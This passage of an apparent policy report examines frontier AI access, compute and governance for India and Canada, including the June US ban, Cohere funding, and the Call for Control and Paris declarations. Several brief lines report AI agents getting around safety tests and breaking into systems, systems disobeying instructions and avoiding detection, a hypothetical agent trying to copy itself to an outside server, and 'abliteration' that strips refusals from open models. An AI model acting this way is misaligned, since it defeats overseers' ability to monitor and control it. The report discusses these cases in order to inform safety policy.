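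The trouble inside the US government suggests that haste and the government's feud with Anthropic explain part of the June order better than a plan to favour Americans does. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. The sequence in which Washington restored access is harder to excuse, because the organisations cleared on 26 June were all American.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Amazon's technique would have worked as well for an American criminal, while a Canadian agency that had passed Anthropic's security checks was an unlikely attacker. The government could have limited Mythos 5 to vetted defenders in any country, which was roughly what Glasswing already did. Its choice also fitted badly with a warning issued that month by the Five Eyes alliance, which includes Canada. DiMolfetta reports that the alliance said frontier AI could speed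 up both cyberattacks and defence against them.

### The executive order and the rules now

On 2 June, ten days before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that aims to let federal agencies test the most advanced models before release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes up to a month of required vetting, but Axios reports that the testing scheme is voluntary and explicitly avoids licensing. Axios is probably right, because Anthropic presents early government access as its own commitment and asks for the rules to become law.

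The June ban made early sharing of models less clearly voluntary. A developer can still decline, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a model within days of its release. This pressure benefits American agencies, but accounts of the executive order mention no equivalent role for Canada's or India's institutes.

By December 2026 the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were gone, and no general US rule appeared to govern which foreigners may use a frontier model. Developers decide who gets access, though for the most sensitive models Washington must also informally consent. Access has widened since June. Enisa had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026), and CERT-In gained access later. But the Commerce Department still has the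 powers it used in June.

Washington's latest rule, in force since 19 November, covers hardware. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned companies. India and Canada are not on that list.

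The same rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers for chip access, with Canada in the top tier and India in the second. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, wants "allied-tier treatment" for India, or at least published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Published criteria would help a bank or cyber agency plan, but India would have to make sure a new system did not put it back in the second tier.

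## How much independence do public compute and domestic models buy?

Public compute and domestic models give India and Canada some protection against losing AI services, but they cannot replace the leading American models. India subsidises the use of about 38,000 chips supplied by private companies, most of them designed by American firms. Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing and up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, its best-known AI developer. If Washington cut off access again, as it did in June, models already running on chips in either country would probably keep working. Very little of the money goes to AI safety, and the spending gives both governments a financial interest in companies they may need to regulate.

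### India's shared chips

The Indian government mostly subsidises the use of chips instead of buying them. Its IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, a little over US$1 billion (a crore is ten million). Of this, ₹4,563 crore, or 44%, is for computing, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*. Companies bid to supply chips at an hourly price, and the mission pays part of each approved user's bill. The 14 successful bidders include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that their data centres are in six cities.

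The pool had 38,231 chips in March 2026, as IANS (2026) reported from Parliament. At the New Delhi summit a month earlier, the government had said another 20,000 would arrive within weeks. They seem to be late, since the government's Digital India website, last updated in November, still gives the total as "more than 38 thousand", and in October officials described a new bidding round for only 10,000.

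To use the chips, a researcher signs in to the mission's portal with a government digital identity, uploads documents and waits for officials to verify them. According to IndiaAI, the applicant then chooses chips from a price list and submits a draft bill with a request for subsidy, which officials approve or reject. Start-ups also need a government certificate, available to firms up to ten years old with turnover of up to ₹100 crore.

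Officials usually quote a price of ₹65 an hour, less than one US dollar. This is probably an average after subsidy, since the winning bids averaged about ₹115 and a 40% subsidy would reduce that to ₹69. The best chips cost more. In the price list that accompanies PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), an Nvidia H100 costs ₹134 an hour on a one-month booking, and the newer B200 costs ₹308. A laboratory that rented eight H100s for 30 days would pay about ₹772,000 without the 40% subsidy and about ₹463,000, or roughly US$5,000, with it.

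Despite these prices, many of the chips are idle. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila, counted just over 300 users and 15,114 chips in use in February, and suggested that bureaucratic hurdles might be to blame. By August the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that in about ten days. The total must leave out the largest grants to model developers, because one of them alone was reportedly for almost twice as many chip-hours. But it still suggests that ordinary researchers use very little of the pool.

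Suppliers have complained about the lack of customers. The government now plans to let them sell computing time to buyers anywhere in the world, and in the latest bidding round it intends to buy five years' use of the new chips itself. At the average bid of ₹115 per chip-hour, running 10,000 chips for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire computing budget. The mission has also been slow to get its money. By February 2026 it had received ₹401 crore, less than 4% of its total five-year budget, according to the personal website veda.ng, which cites a parliamentary reply.

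### What the chips have produced

The mission has chosen 12 teams to build 20 models. Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay, has released multilingual models. Gnani AI has a speech model, and Avataar AI has a video-generation model. Soket and ZenteiQ have also released models, while several other teams, including Tech Mahindra's, expect to need another 12 to 15 months, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026).

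Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that more than 85% of over ₹1,100 crore in compute support went to Indian generative models. It describes the money as disbursed, but the mission had received much less cash than that, so most of the support must have been allocated but not yet paid.

Construction World reports that some Indian models beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. That is plausible, since American developers have less reason to focus on documents such as land records in Kannada. A senior official made a much broader claim to Business Standard, that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the "capacity" of frontier models, but did not name a test. Without one, the figure means little, because a model could score 80% as well as a frontier model on school mathematics and still be unable to do any of the long software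 tasks that make the frontier model valuable or dangerous.

The government may act on this claim. Officials told Business Standard that they might ask critical departments, such as defence, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. This would protect those departments from another American cutoff, but it could also leave them with a weaker model for finding flaws in their own software, which is the problem India's cyber agency had in the summer. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could help by testing the Indian models before departments depend on them.

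In November, Sarvam showed how hard it is to run a business on Indian models alone. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes its new Token Factory service, which offers Sarvam's own model alongside open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Critics objected that a company with public support for building Indian AI was selling Chinese AI. The government denied any misuse of its support, and Sarvam said the commercial service runs on privately funded chips, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). This answers the accusation of misuse, though free or cheap training time leaves a company more of its own money for other things.

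The company that was meant to make India self-reliant is selling access to Chinese models on American-designed chips. The service still gives India more independence than the backlash implied, because the models run on computers in India and neither Beijing nor Washington can easily switch them off. But Indian engineers did not train the models and may not detect a hidden weakness in them.

### Could India train a frontier model?

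On paper, the shared pool is large enough to train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so a reasonable allowance for a modern chip is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, less than half of an H100's peak. For 38,000 chips, the time needed is:

10^26 ÷ (38,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or about 76 days.

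This calculation overstates India's training capacity because it treats every chip as a modern one made for training. The official price list also includes Nvidia's small L4 and Amazon's Inferentia2, which are mainly for running finished models. The B200s are faster than the calculation assumes, but the speed of a training run isn't the sum of its chips' speeds. Chips that share the work have to exchange results constantly, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones.

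The chips in India's public compute pool are also hard to combine for one large training run because they belong to more than a dozen companies in different cities. Special cables let thousands of chips within a data centre exchange results almost instantly, but the links between cities are far slower. Engineers can train a model across several sites, but they lose efficiency and need the owners to cooperate. They would also have to remove all other users, including the hospitals and start-ups for which India created the pool.

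| Chips used | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| All 38,000, treated as identical and in one place | 76 days |
| The 14,376 H100s and H200s from the first bidding round | 201 days |
| Sarvam's reported 4,096 H100s | 706 days |

The last row is the most realistic because it is the only one that describes chips the government has reportedly given to a single developer. Sarvam got them for six months, according to veda.ng, which cites press reports. If Sarvam had used every hour to train one model, it could have reached about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but about a quarter of California's. Each model probably used much less, because Sarvam has released at least two large models and must have spent some of the time on experiments.

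Frontier training runs also keep growing. Under the same generous assumptions, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would occupy the entire pool for more than a year.

Private companies may soon have far more computing power than the public programme. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Yotta, one of the programme's suppliers, plans to order 95,000 Nvidia chips of the two newest generations. That is two and a half times the number in the pool, and each chip is much faster than an H100. If the order goes through, India will have the hardware for a frontier-scale training run, but Yotta's customers will decide how to use it. The state has ordered one system for itself, a 1.1-exaflop machine in Delhi. That is 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to roughly 1,100 H100s if the government measures speed in the usual way for AI.

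### Canada's C$2 billion

Canada's compute strategy, announced in December 2024, divided C$2 billion into three parts. Up to C$700 million was to help companies and universities build AI data centres, up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputing, and up to C$300 million was to help smaller firms pay for computing time. The first large award, C$240 million, went to Cohere to use a new data centre in Ontario that the American company CoreWeave was to run. A national supercomputer takes years to buy and build, so much of the public capacity probably does not exist yet.

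Meta's planned data centre in Alberta will cost C$13 billion, six and a half times the cost of the whole Canadian programme. David Lametti, Canada's UN ambassador, told the Council on Foreign Relations that "the real digital divide" is between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one.

Canada can benefit from public compute without having as much as Meta. A few thousand public chips would let university researchers study open models and let hospitals keep patients' records on Canadian machines. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a choice between control and cost. Foreign governments and companies would find it harder to restrict compute that Canada owns, but Canada will have less of it than American cloud companies offer, and it will probably be more expensive. Money spent on it also cannot go toward helping Canadian businesses use AI.

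Canadian authorities can set conditions on the Alberta data centre's electricity and water, and could tax it. But Meta will decide which models run there, and it has to obey American law, including the 2018 CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

### The stake in Cohere

On 29 October 2026, Mark Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in return for shares. The money will come in stages, with regular reports on the company's progress. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere has agreed to:

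- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates
- keep working with the Canadian safety institute on the safe development and use of advanced AI

The conditions on jobs and computing have numbers and dates, but the safety condition has neither and does not mention testing models before release. Because Cohere already had an agreement with the institute, the safety condition may not require it to do anything new.

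The government will be a small shareholder in Cohere. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports a valuation of $36 billion and more than 60 investors. If the valuation is in Canadian dollars, C$1.6 billion would buy between 4% and 5% of the company. The investment is part of a funding round that could reach $7 billion, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). Canada will not have enough votes to direct the company, so its influence will come mainly from the conditions on the investment and its power to withhold the next payment.

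Cohere is also becoming less purely Canadian. In April it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that sells AI to businesses and governments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The Schwarz Group, a German retail company, is investing alongside Canada, Bell and Nvidia. The merger makes commercial sense because neither Canada nor Germany has a market as large as America's, and both have customers who want an alternative to American suppliers. But in a crisis, the two governments might each want the company to put their own agencies first. The promise to keep the headquarters in Canada helps, but much of the engineering could move elsewhere even if the headquarters stays in Toronto.

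Cohere is the largest AI company outside the United States and China, according to its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. It is strongest at selling systems that organisations can run privately, and Trinh reports that it has 300 customers, including the Royal Bank of Canada and Fujitsu. A bank that depends on a Cohere system running on its own machines would be much safer from a foreign cutoff than one that uses Claude. But Cohere's systems would not be an adequate substitute on tasks that only the best models can do.

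### What India and Canada still need from others

Both countries depend on American chip designs. India's public compute pool uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Amazon only rents out its AI chips through its own cloud, so the Indian firm that offers them is reselling an American service. The Digital India website says that advanced AI chips are "primarily manufactured in one country", without naming it. The main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there would hurt Indian and Canadian plans even if the US government approved every sale.

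The US government decides which countries can buy the most advanced chips. Its first controls on AI chips, in 2022, targeted China, and India and Canada could still buy the chips without much trouble. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, Canada could have imported them without limit. India would have been limited to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, though an agreement between the Indian and American governments could have doubled that number. Yotta's order alone would have exceeded India's limit unless the company had obtained special American approval.

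The US rule of November 2026 could still limit India's programme, because it covers overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Indian suppliers who want to sell idle capacity to "anyone globally", as an official told Business Standard, will have to check their customers against an American list unless they will never need more American chips.

An export rule can stop future shipments of chips, but it does not remove those already installed in Mumbai. A country that owns its hardware can therefore keep using it for some time, perhaps several years, before the chips are too old or too few. Domestic models are similarly secure. Users of Fable 5 lost access to it in an evening, whereas Sarvam's models will run for as long as someone maintains the machines.

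India hopes to make its chip supply more reliable through Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The group's declaration covers cooperation on minerals, chip manufacturing, energy and computing, but it is a political statement and does not guarantee members any chips. Membership may still help Indian officials get access to decision-makers in Washington. Canada attended the launch meeting in December 2025 but was not among the first to sign, and it is unclear whether it has joined since. Its minerals and energy, which the group wants, would give it bargaining power as a member. However, a formal commitment to an American supply chain would fit awkwardly with Carney's effort to rely less on the United States.

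### How much goes to safety?

India's budget for "Safe and Trusted AI", which includes the safety institute, is ₹20.46 crore. That is 0.2% of the mission's total budget and a fifth of its allocation for overheads and contingencies. If the institute spent all of it on computing at ₹140 per GPU-hour, it could run about 167 H100s for a year but would have no money left for staff.

Even so, 167 chips would be enough for many experiments on open models. India could also help safety researchers cheaply by giving them chips that would otherwise be idle. If the government buys five years' use of 10,000 chips, as it plans, it will pay for every hour whether or not anyone uses the chips. Reserving 1% of those hours for safety research would provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, almost half of what the government had approved for all 237 projects by August. Universities would still need an easier application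 process, since the current one has left thousands of chips without users.

Canada has promised its safety institute a total of C$100 million, if the latest C$50 million is new money. Cohere could receive about 18 times as much, C$1.84 billion, in share investment and earlier support. The comparison is slightly unfair because the share investment may make a profit and some of Cohere's work concerns safety. But the institute has to hire from the same labour market as Cohere, which will soon have at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs to fill.

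Canada's C$2 billion compute programme supports users such as companies and universities, but has no separate stream for safety research. Safety researchers can apply, but they may lose to applicants who promise a product, especially in the parts of the programme meant to help Canadian firms grow.

### Would a government regulate its own developer?

The best evidence that domestic developers make governments reluctant to regulate comes from Europe. In late 2023, as negotiators finished the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had argued that strict rules would hold them back. The EU adopted duties for general-purpose models anyway, but the three governments had come close to removing them. Aleph Alpha is now merging with the company Canada is investing in.

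A government that owns shares in an AI company has a stronger reason to hesitate over regulation than France or Germany had. If Canada required expensive tests before release, it could reduce the value of its own investment and make the promised jobs harder to deliver. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, is in a particularly awkward position because he shares responsibility for both the safety institute's results and Cohere's success. India has a similar conflict on a smaller scale. It may take 1–2% of Sarvam through instruments linked to its compute support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

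Whether safety rules conflict with support for a domestic developer depends on the rules. A duty that starts at 10^26 operations would apply to OpenAI and Google but not to Sarvam or, for now, Cohere. A government could therefore support both frontier safety and its own developer, and might even welcome the compliance costs for foreign rivals. Canada's chatbot bill is also unlikely to affect Cohere much, because the company sells mainly to businesses. But if Cohere uses its new funding to train a model above the compute threshold, Canada would come under pressure to raise the threshold.

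A domestic developer can also make a government more willing to pass laws that foreign companies oppose. Ministers can worry less about a company's threat to leave the country if hospitals and departments have an alternative. Officials also learn from a developer they can visit. The Canadian institute could practise on Cohere's unreleased models and then approach larger companies with better questions. But these benefits require a substitute that people would accept, and most Canadians who use ChatGPT have probably never used a Cohere product.

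In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that companies with public support must remain accountable for the capabilities they were expected to develop, and that India should judge its success by the depth of its AI industry rather than the number of companies it selects. That depth also matters for regulation, because a government has a lot to lose from a rule that hurts its one favoured developer, but much less if it has dozens of smaller firms and one of them fails a test.

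Governments can also attach safety conditions to public money without passing a law. Canada is paying Cohere in stages, so it could make a later payment conditional on the safety institute testing each major model before release and publishing the main results. India could ask the same of the teams that receive subsidised chips. Cohere would have good reason to accept, since its customers are banks and governments that care about reliability. Neither government has announced such a condition, and it will be harder to add one after the last payment.

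## Which coalitions have middle powers formed on frontier AI?

Middle powers formed two loose coalitions on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and a possible international body to oversee them. In November, a smaller group of governments signed a declaration in Paris alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Canada joined both. India was not among the early signatories of either text, although others could still sign. Neither text includes a penalty for a government or company that ignores it.

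### Carney's Davos speech

Mark Carney set out his foreign policy at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He argued that great powers had turned economic ties into weapons, and that countries like Canada had to become stronger at home and work together abroad. He called this cooperation "variable geometry", a phrase European officials had long used for projects that only some EU members join. Carney used it to mean choosing different partners for different issues, and his examples included the coalition supporting Ukraine, buyers' clubs for critical minerals, and a link between the EU and a Pacific trade bloc.

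The aim on AI was to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". The Council on Foreign Relations treats this line as central to Canada's approach. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and most of them are American.

Groups like these can form quickly because they do not have to wait for the most reluctant countries. But those countries then stay outside, and on frontier AI they include the two countries where the developers are based.

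By June, at least one Canadian policy adviser thought the speech had led to very little. The adviser spoke at an AI safety meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, under rules that kept speakers anonymous. *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (Nichols, 2026) reports that participants wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies, independent of Washington and Beijing. Canada had several AI partnerships by then, but most were about using the technology.

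### Canada's partners in Europe and the G7

Britain is Canada's closest partner on frontier risk, through the information exchange that the two governments renewed in October. Canada's ties with the EU are broader and focus less on safety. The memorandum on AI that Canada and the EU signed in December 2025 deals mainly with adoption, computing infrastructure and research.

Canada's G7 presidency in 2025 had a similar emphasis. The leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, that June and issued a statement on AI and prosperity, which covered help for small businesses, AI in government services and the energy that data centres need. The agenda was reasonable for a meeting that included the Trump administration, but it added little on dangerous capabilities.

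The G7's main work on frontier models is the Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its presidency in 2023. By that October the group had agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions developers should take, such as testing for risks before and after release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. Since February 2025 developers have been able to use a common questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to describe how they apply the code.

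The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and a government with few specialists can read the answers for free. But each company decides what to disclose, and nobody checks the answers against the company's internal records. India and Canada both belong to the wider group of countries that support the process, making it one of the few arrangements on advanced AI that include both of them and the United States.

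France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Before the leaders' summit at Évian in June, digital ministers met in Paris and adopted a declaration on AI governance, open AI, children's safety online and the energy demands of digital infrastructure. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection* quotes the declaration's call for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", which resembles the wording of the New Delhi Declaration. The G7 declaration also encourages more small firms to use AI.

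The Évian summit opened three days after the US government's order on Anthropic's models, giving leaders a recent example of dependence to discuss. The signatories of the Paris call in November listed the summit's meeting on AI among the foundations of their own agreement. India attended as a partner country. The day before the summit, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi opened a fair for Indian technology in Nice and strengthened a partnership that includes AI and space, according to franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle, espace… Emmanuel Macron et Narendra Modi consolident leur "partenariat stratégique"* (2026). India practises its own variable geometry, having chaired BRICS and joined an American supply-chain group in the same year.

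### What links India and Canada

India and Canada barely had working relations when Carney took office. In September 2023 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said there were credible allegations linking Indian government agents to the killing of Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Sikh activist, in British Columbia. India rejected the accusation. A year later each country expelled six of the other's diplomats.

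Carney invited Modi to the Kananaskis summit, where they agreed to send high commissioners back to each other's capitals. In November 2025, during the G20 summit in Johannesburg, they and Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australia-Canada-India Technology and Innovation Partnership. It covers clean energy, supply chains for critical minerals, and the development and wide adoption of AI. Carney then visited India in early 2026, on a trip mostly about trade and energy.

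The partnership's announced aims cover the benefits of AI, the easiest part of the subject for the three governments to agree on, but not frontier safety.

The partnership could still be useful for safety. Canada and Australia belong to the Network of government testing bodies, and Canada's institute has already tested models in Telugu, an Indian language. The three governments could pay Indian researchers to write and check such tests, and give the results to the Network. This would cost little and would not require India to join, but none of the three has announced such a project.

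### The Call for Control

By September 2026, AI agents had got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the appeal when it was published, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

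Carney, who had credited Stubb with the idea of "values-based realism" in his Davos speech, was one of the signatories. The others included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, the foreign ministers of Türkiye and Bahrain, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The leaders outnumber the countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

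The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long and makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
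3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

These demands go well beyond the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention frontier models. The first demand is ambiguous, though. It calls for a mandatory test, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise to pass a law requiring one. Neither of Canada's two digital bills, for example, would require such a test.

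The third demand requires states to agree on the threshold at which a model would trigger a meeting, and the ministers who promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds have not produced any. The leaders' phrase "explore creating" is also cautious, given that they had just warned that AI could outpace their ability to manage it.

The signatures are better evidence of who cares about frontier risk than the UN consultation earlier in the year, because each leader endorsed a specific text. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed, although South Africa had not endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The two presidents don't speak for all of Africa, but their signatures make it harder to argue that only rich countries worry about loss of control.

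A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatories, so one more country had probably joined. Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. That week, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Britain, France and Japan would sign the Paris call in November.

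Some campaigners wanted faster action. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the leaders by asking for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build more capable AI, which can then speed up the next round. The leaders' text does not mention it, and a test just before release would come too late to control what a company does with a model in its own laboratories.

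### The Security Council and India's position

The UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and neither Canada nor India has a seat this year. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the Council's elected members, had signed the Call for Control.

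Scientists and company executives made the most detailed proposals. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio described systems that had disobeyed instructions and tried to avoid detection. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

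Governments need a common definition of an incident to compare their counts. If one government includes an agent's failed break-ins and another includes only successful ones, their totals will differ even when the agents behave identically.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. He also asked for common ways to measure capabilities and secure channels for warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and creating systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the executives as pleading for controls on their own technology. They could have adopted many of these controls without the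 UN, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so their request for common rules is at least consistent.

At a meeting of Global South countries that he chaired in New York that week, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead emphasised that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). He also wanted developing countries to have a larger role in AI governance (Outlook India, *Need Greater Inclusion*, 2026).

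On 26 September Jaishankar told the General Assembly, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) explains that he meant the freedom to choose which models to develop and how to use them. He also warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias, and said a technology that had promised hope now caused anxiety.

India did discuss security when Jaishankar and Greece's foreign minister, George Gerapetritis, led a session on AI and peace that focused on the sea. In Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), Jaishankar says AI could improve rescues and help identify suspicious ships, but could also help attackers carry out reconnaissance and find weak points. He cites a "New Delhi Declaration" that supports democratic access to AI and secure, trustworthy systems.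 Prokerala takes this to be the declaration of that month's BRICS summit, but the wording closely matches the February declaration of India's AI summit.

At the UN in late November, India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). This demand concerns how armies use AI and would not affect a developer's decision to release a model to the public.

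These speeches are evidence of India's priorities, but they don't establish why it didn't sign. Parts of the Call for Control would suit India well, especially the demand that every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. An international institution could limit a nation's right to "shape its ecosystem", depending on the institution's powers, which the leaders did not specify.

### What the Paris call contains

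Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also joined the discussion, but that the United States did not sign the resulting declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

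The first six states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All of them except France had also signed the Call for Control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies:

- Three American developers: Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Seven others: Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Sakana AI and Synthesia

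Four research and civil-society groups also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. Bengio, a Canadian scientist, thus had a part in the UN scientific panel, the Security Council meeting and the Paris call, and is present in more of these forums than the Canadian government.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to the Dutch government's copy of the declaration (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Britain's signature is particularly useful because its institute has more experience of testing unreleased models than any other signatory's. India is not on the Dutch list of 10 November either, but the declaration remained open to new endorsements, so India's absence does not mean it refused to sign.

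The two copies differ slightly, evidently because the declaration was edited after the first version went out. The Canadian list includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company, but the Dutch list does not. Both texts call for immediate results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch text adds "verification". The addition matters because verification means checking whether a company has done what it reports.

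The signatories made three groups of promises, some shared and some specific to governments or developers:

| | Governments | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Help to build shared standards, tests and a public repository | Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks; support outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Accountability | Recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Be able to shut down models under their control; monitor new capabilities; protect internal researchers who report problems |
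| Warning and response | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Share timely information about serious incidents with governments and other companies |

The parties agreed to focus their evaluations on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomy, including loss of control. They also promised to publish the results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. The repository might contain benchmarks, stress test results and methods for attacking a model's safeguards. India's Trusted AI Commons is a similar idea, so the two projects could share material even if India never signs.

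The most concrete promise from developers is to have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use as well as in public products. This improves on rules that start at release, because an agent with access to a company's own computers can do damage before any customer uses it. But the promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it excludes copies of open models that other people have downloaded.

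The signatories also tried to address that problem. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that edits an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They recognised the importance of dealing with it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they did not agree on a safeguard that would survive such editing.

Early warning could be the most valuable part of the Paris text for countries without a frontier developer. If a company finds that its agent tried and failed to copy itself to an outside server, an ordinary incident rule might not apply because no one was harmed. The Paris text includes "precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover such a near miss and let other companies check their own agents. The parties recognised the value of sharing these signals, but agreed only to explore whether an international mechanism "would help".

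### What would enforce the call

The Paris declaration has no deadline, penalty, secretariat or body to judge compliance. CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, told Stanciuc that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. A developer could therefore publish alarming results from a model's evaluation and still release the model. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger in this respect, because companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases.

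*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) leaves open how the promises will be enforced and how much they can achieve without the United States and China. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, which suggests that enforcement would depend on national law, whose strength differs greatly from one signatory to another.

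France, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU, so a company that breaks its Paris promises there may also breach the AI Act where the two overlap. Canada has no safety standard that frontier developers must meet, so "strict compliance" there currently means very little. The Canadian government could recognise a foreign standard, such as the EU's code of practice, much faster than it could write its own, but it would still need a law to punish a company that ignored the standard.

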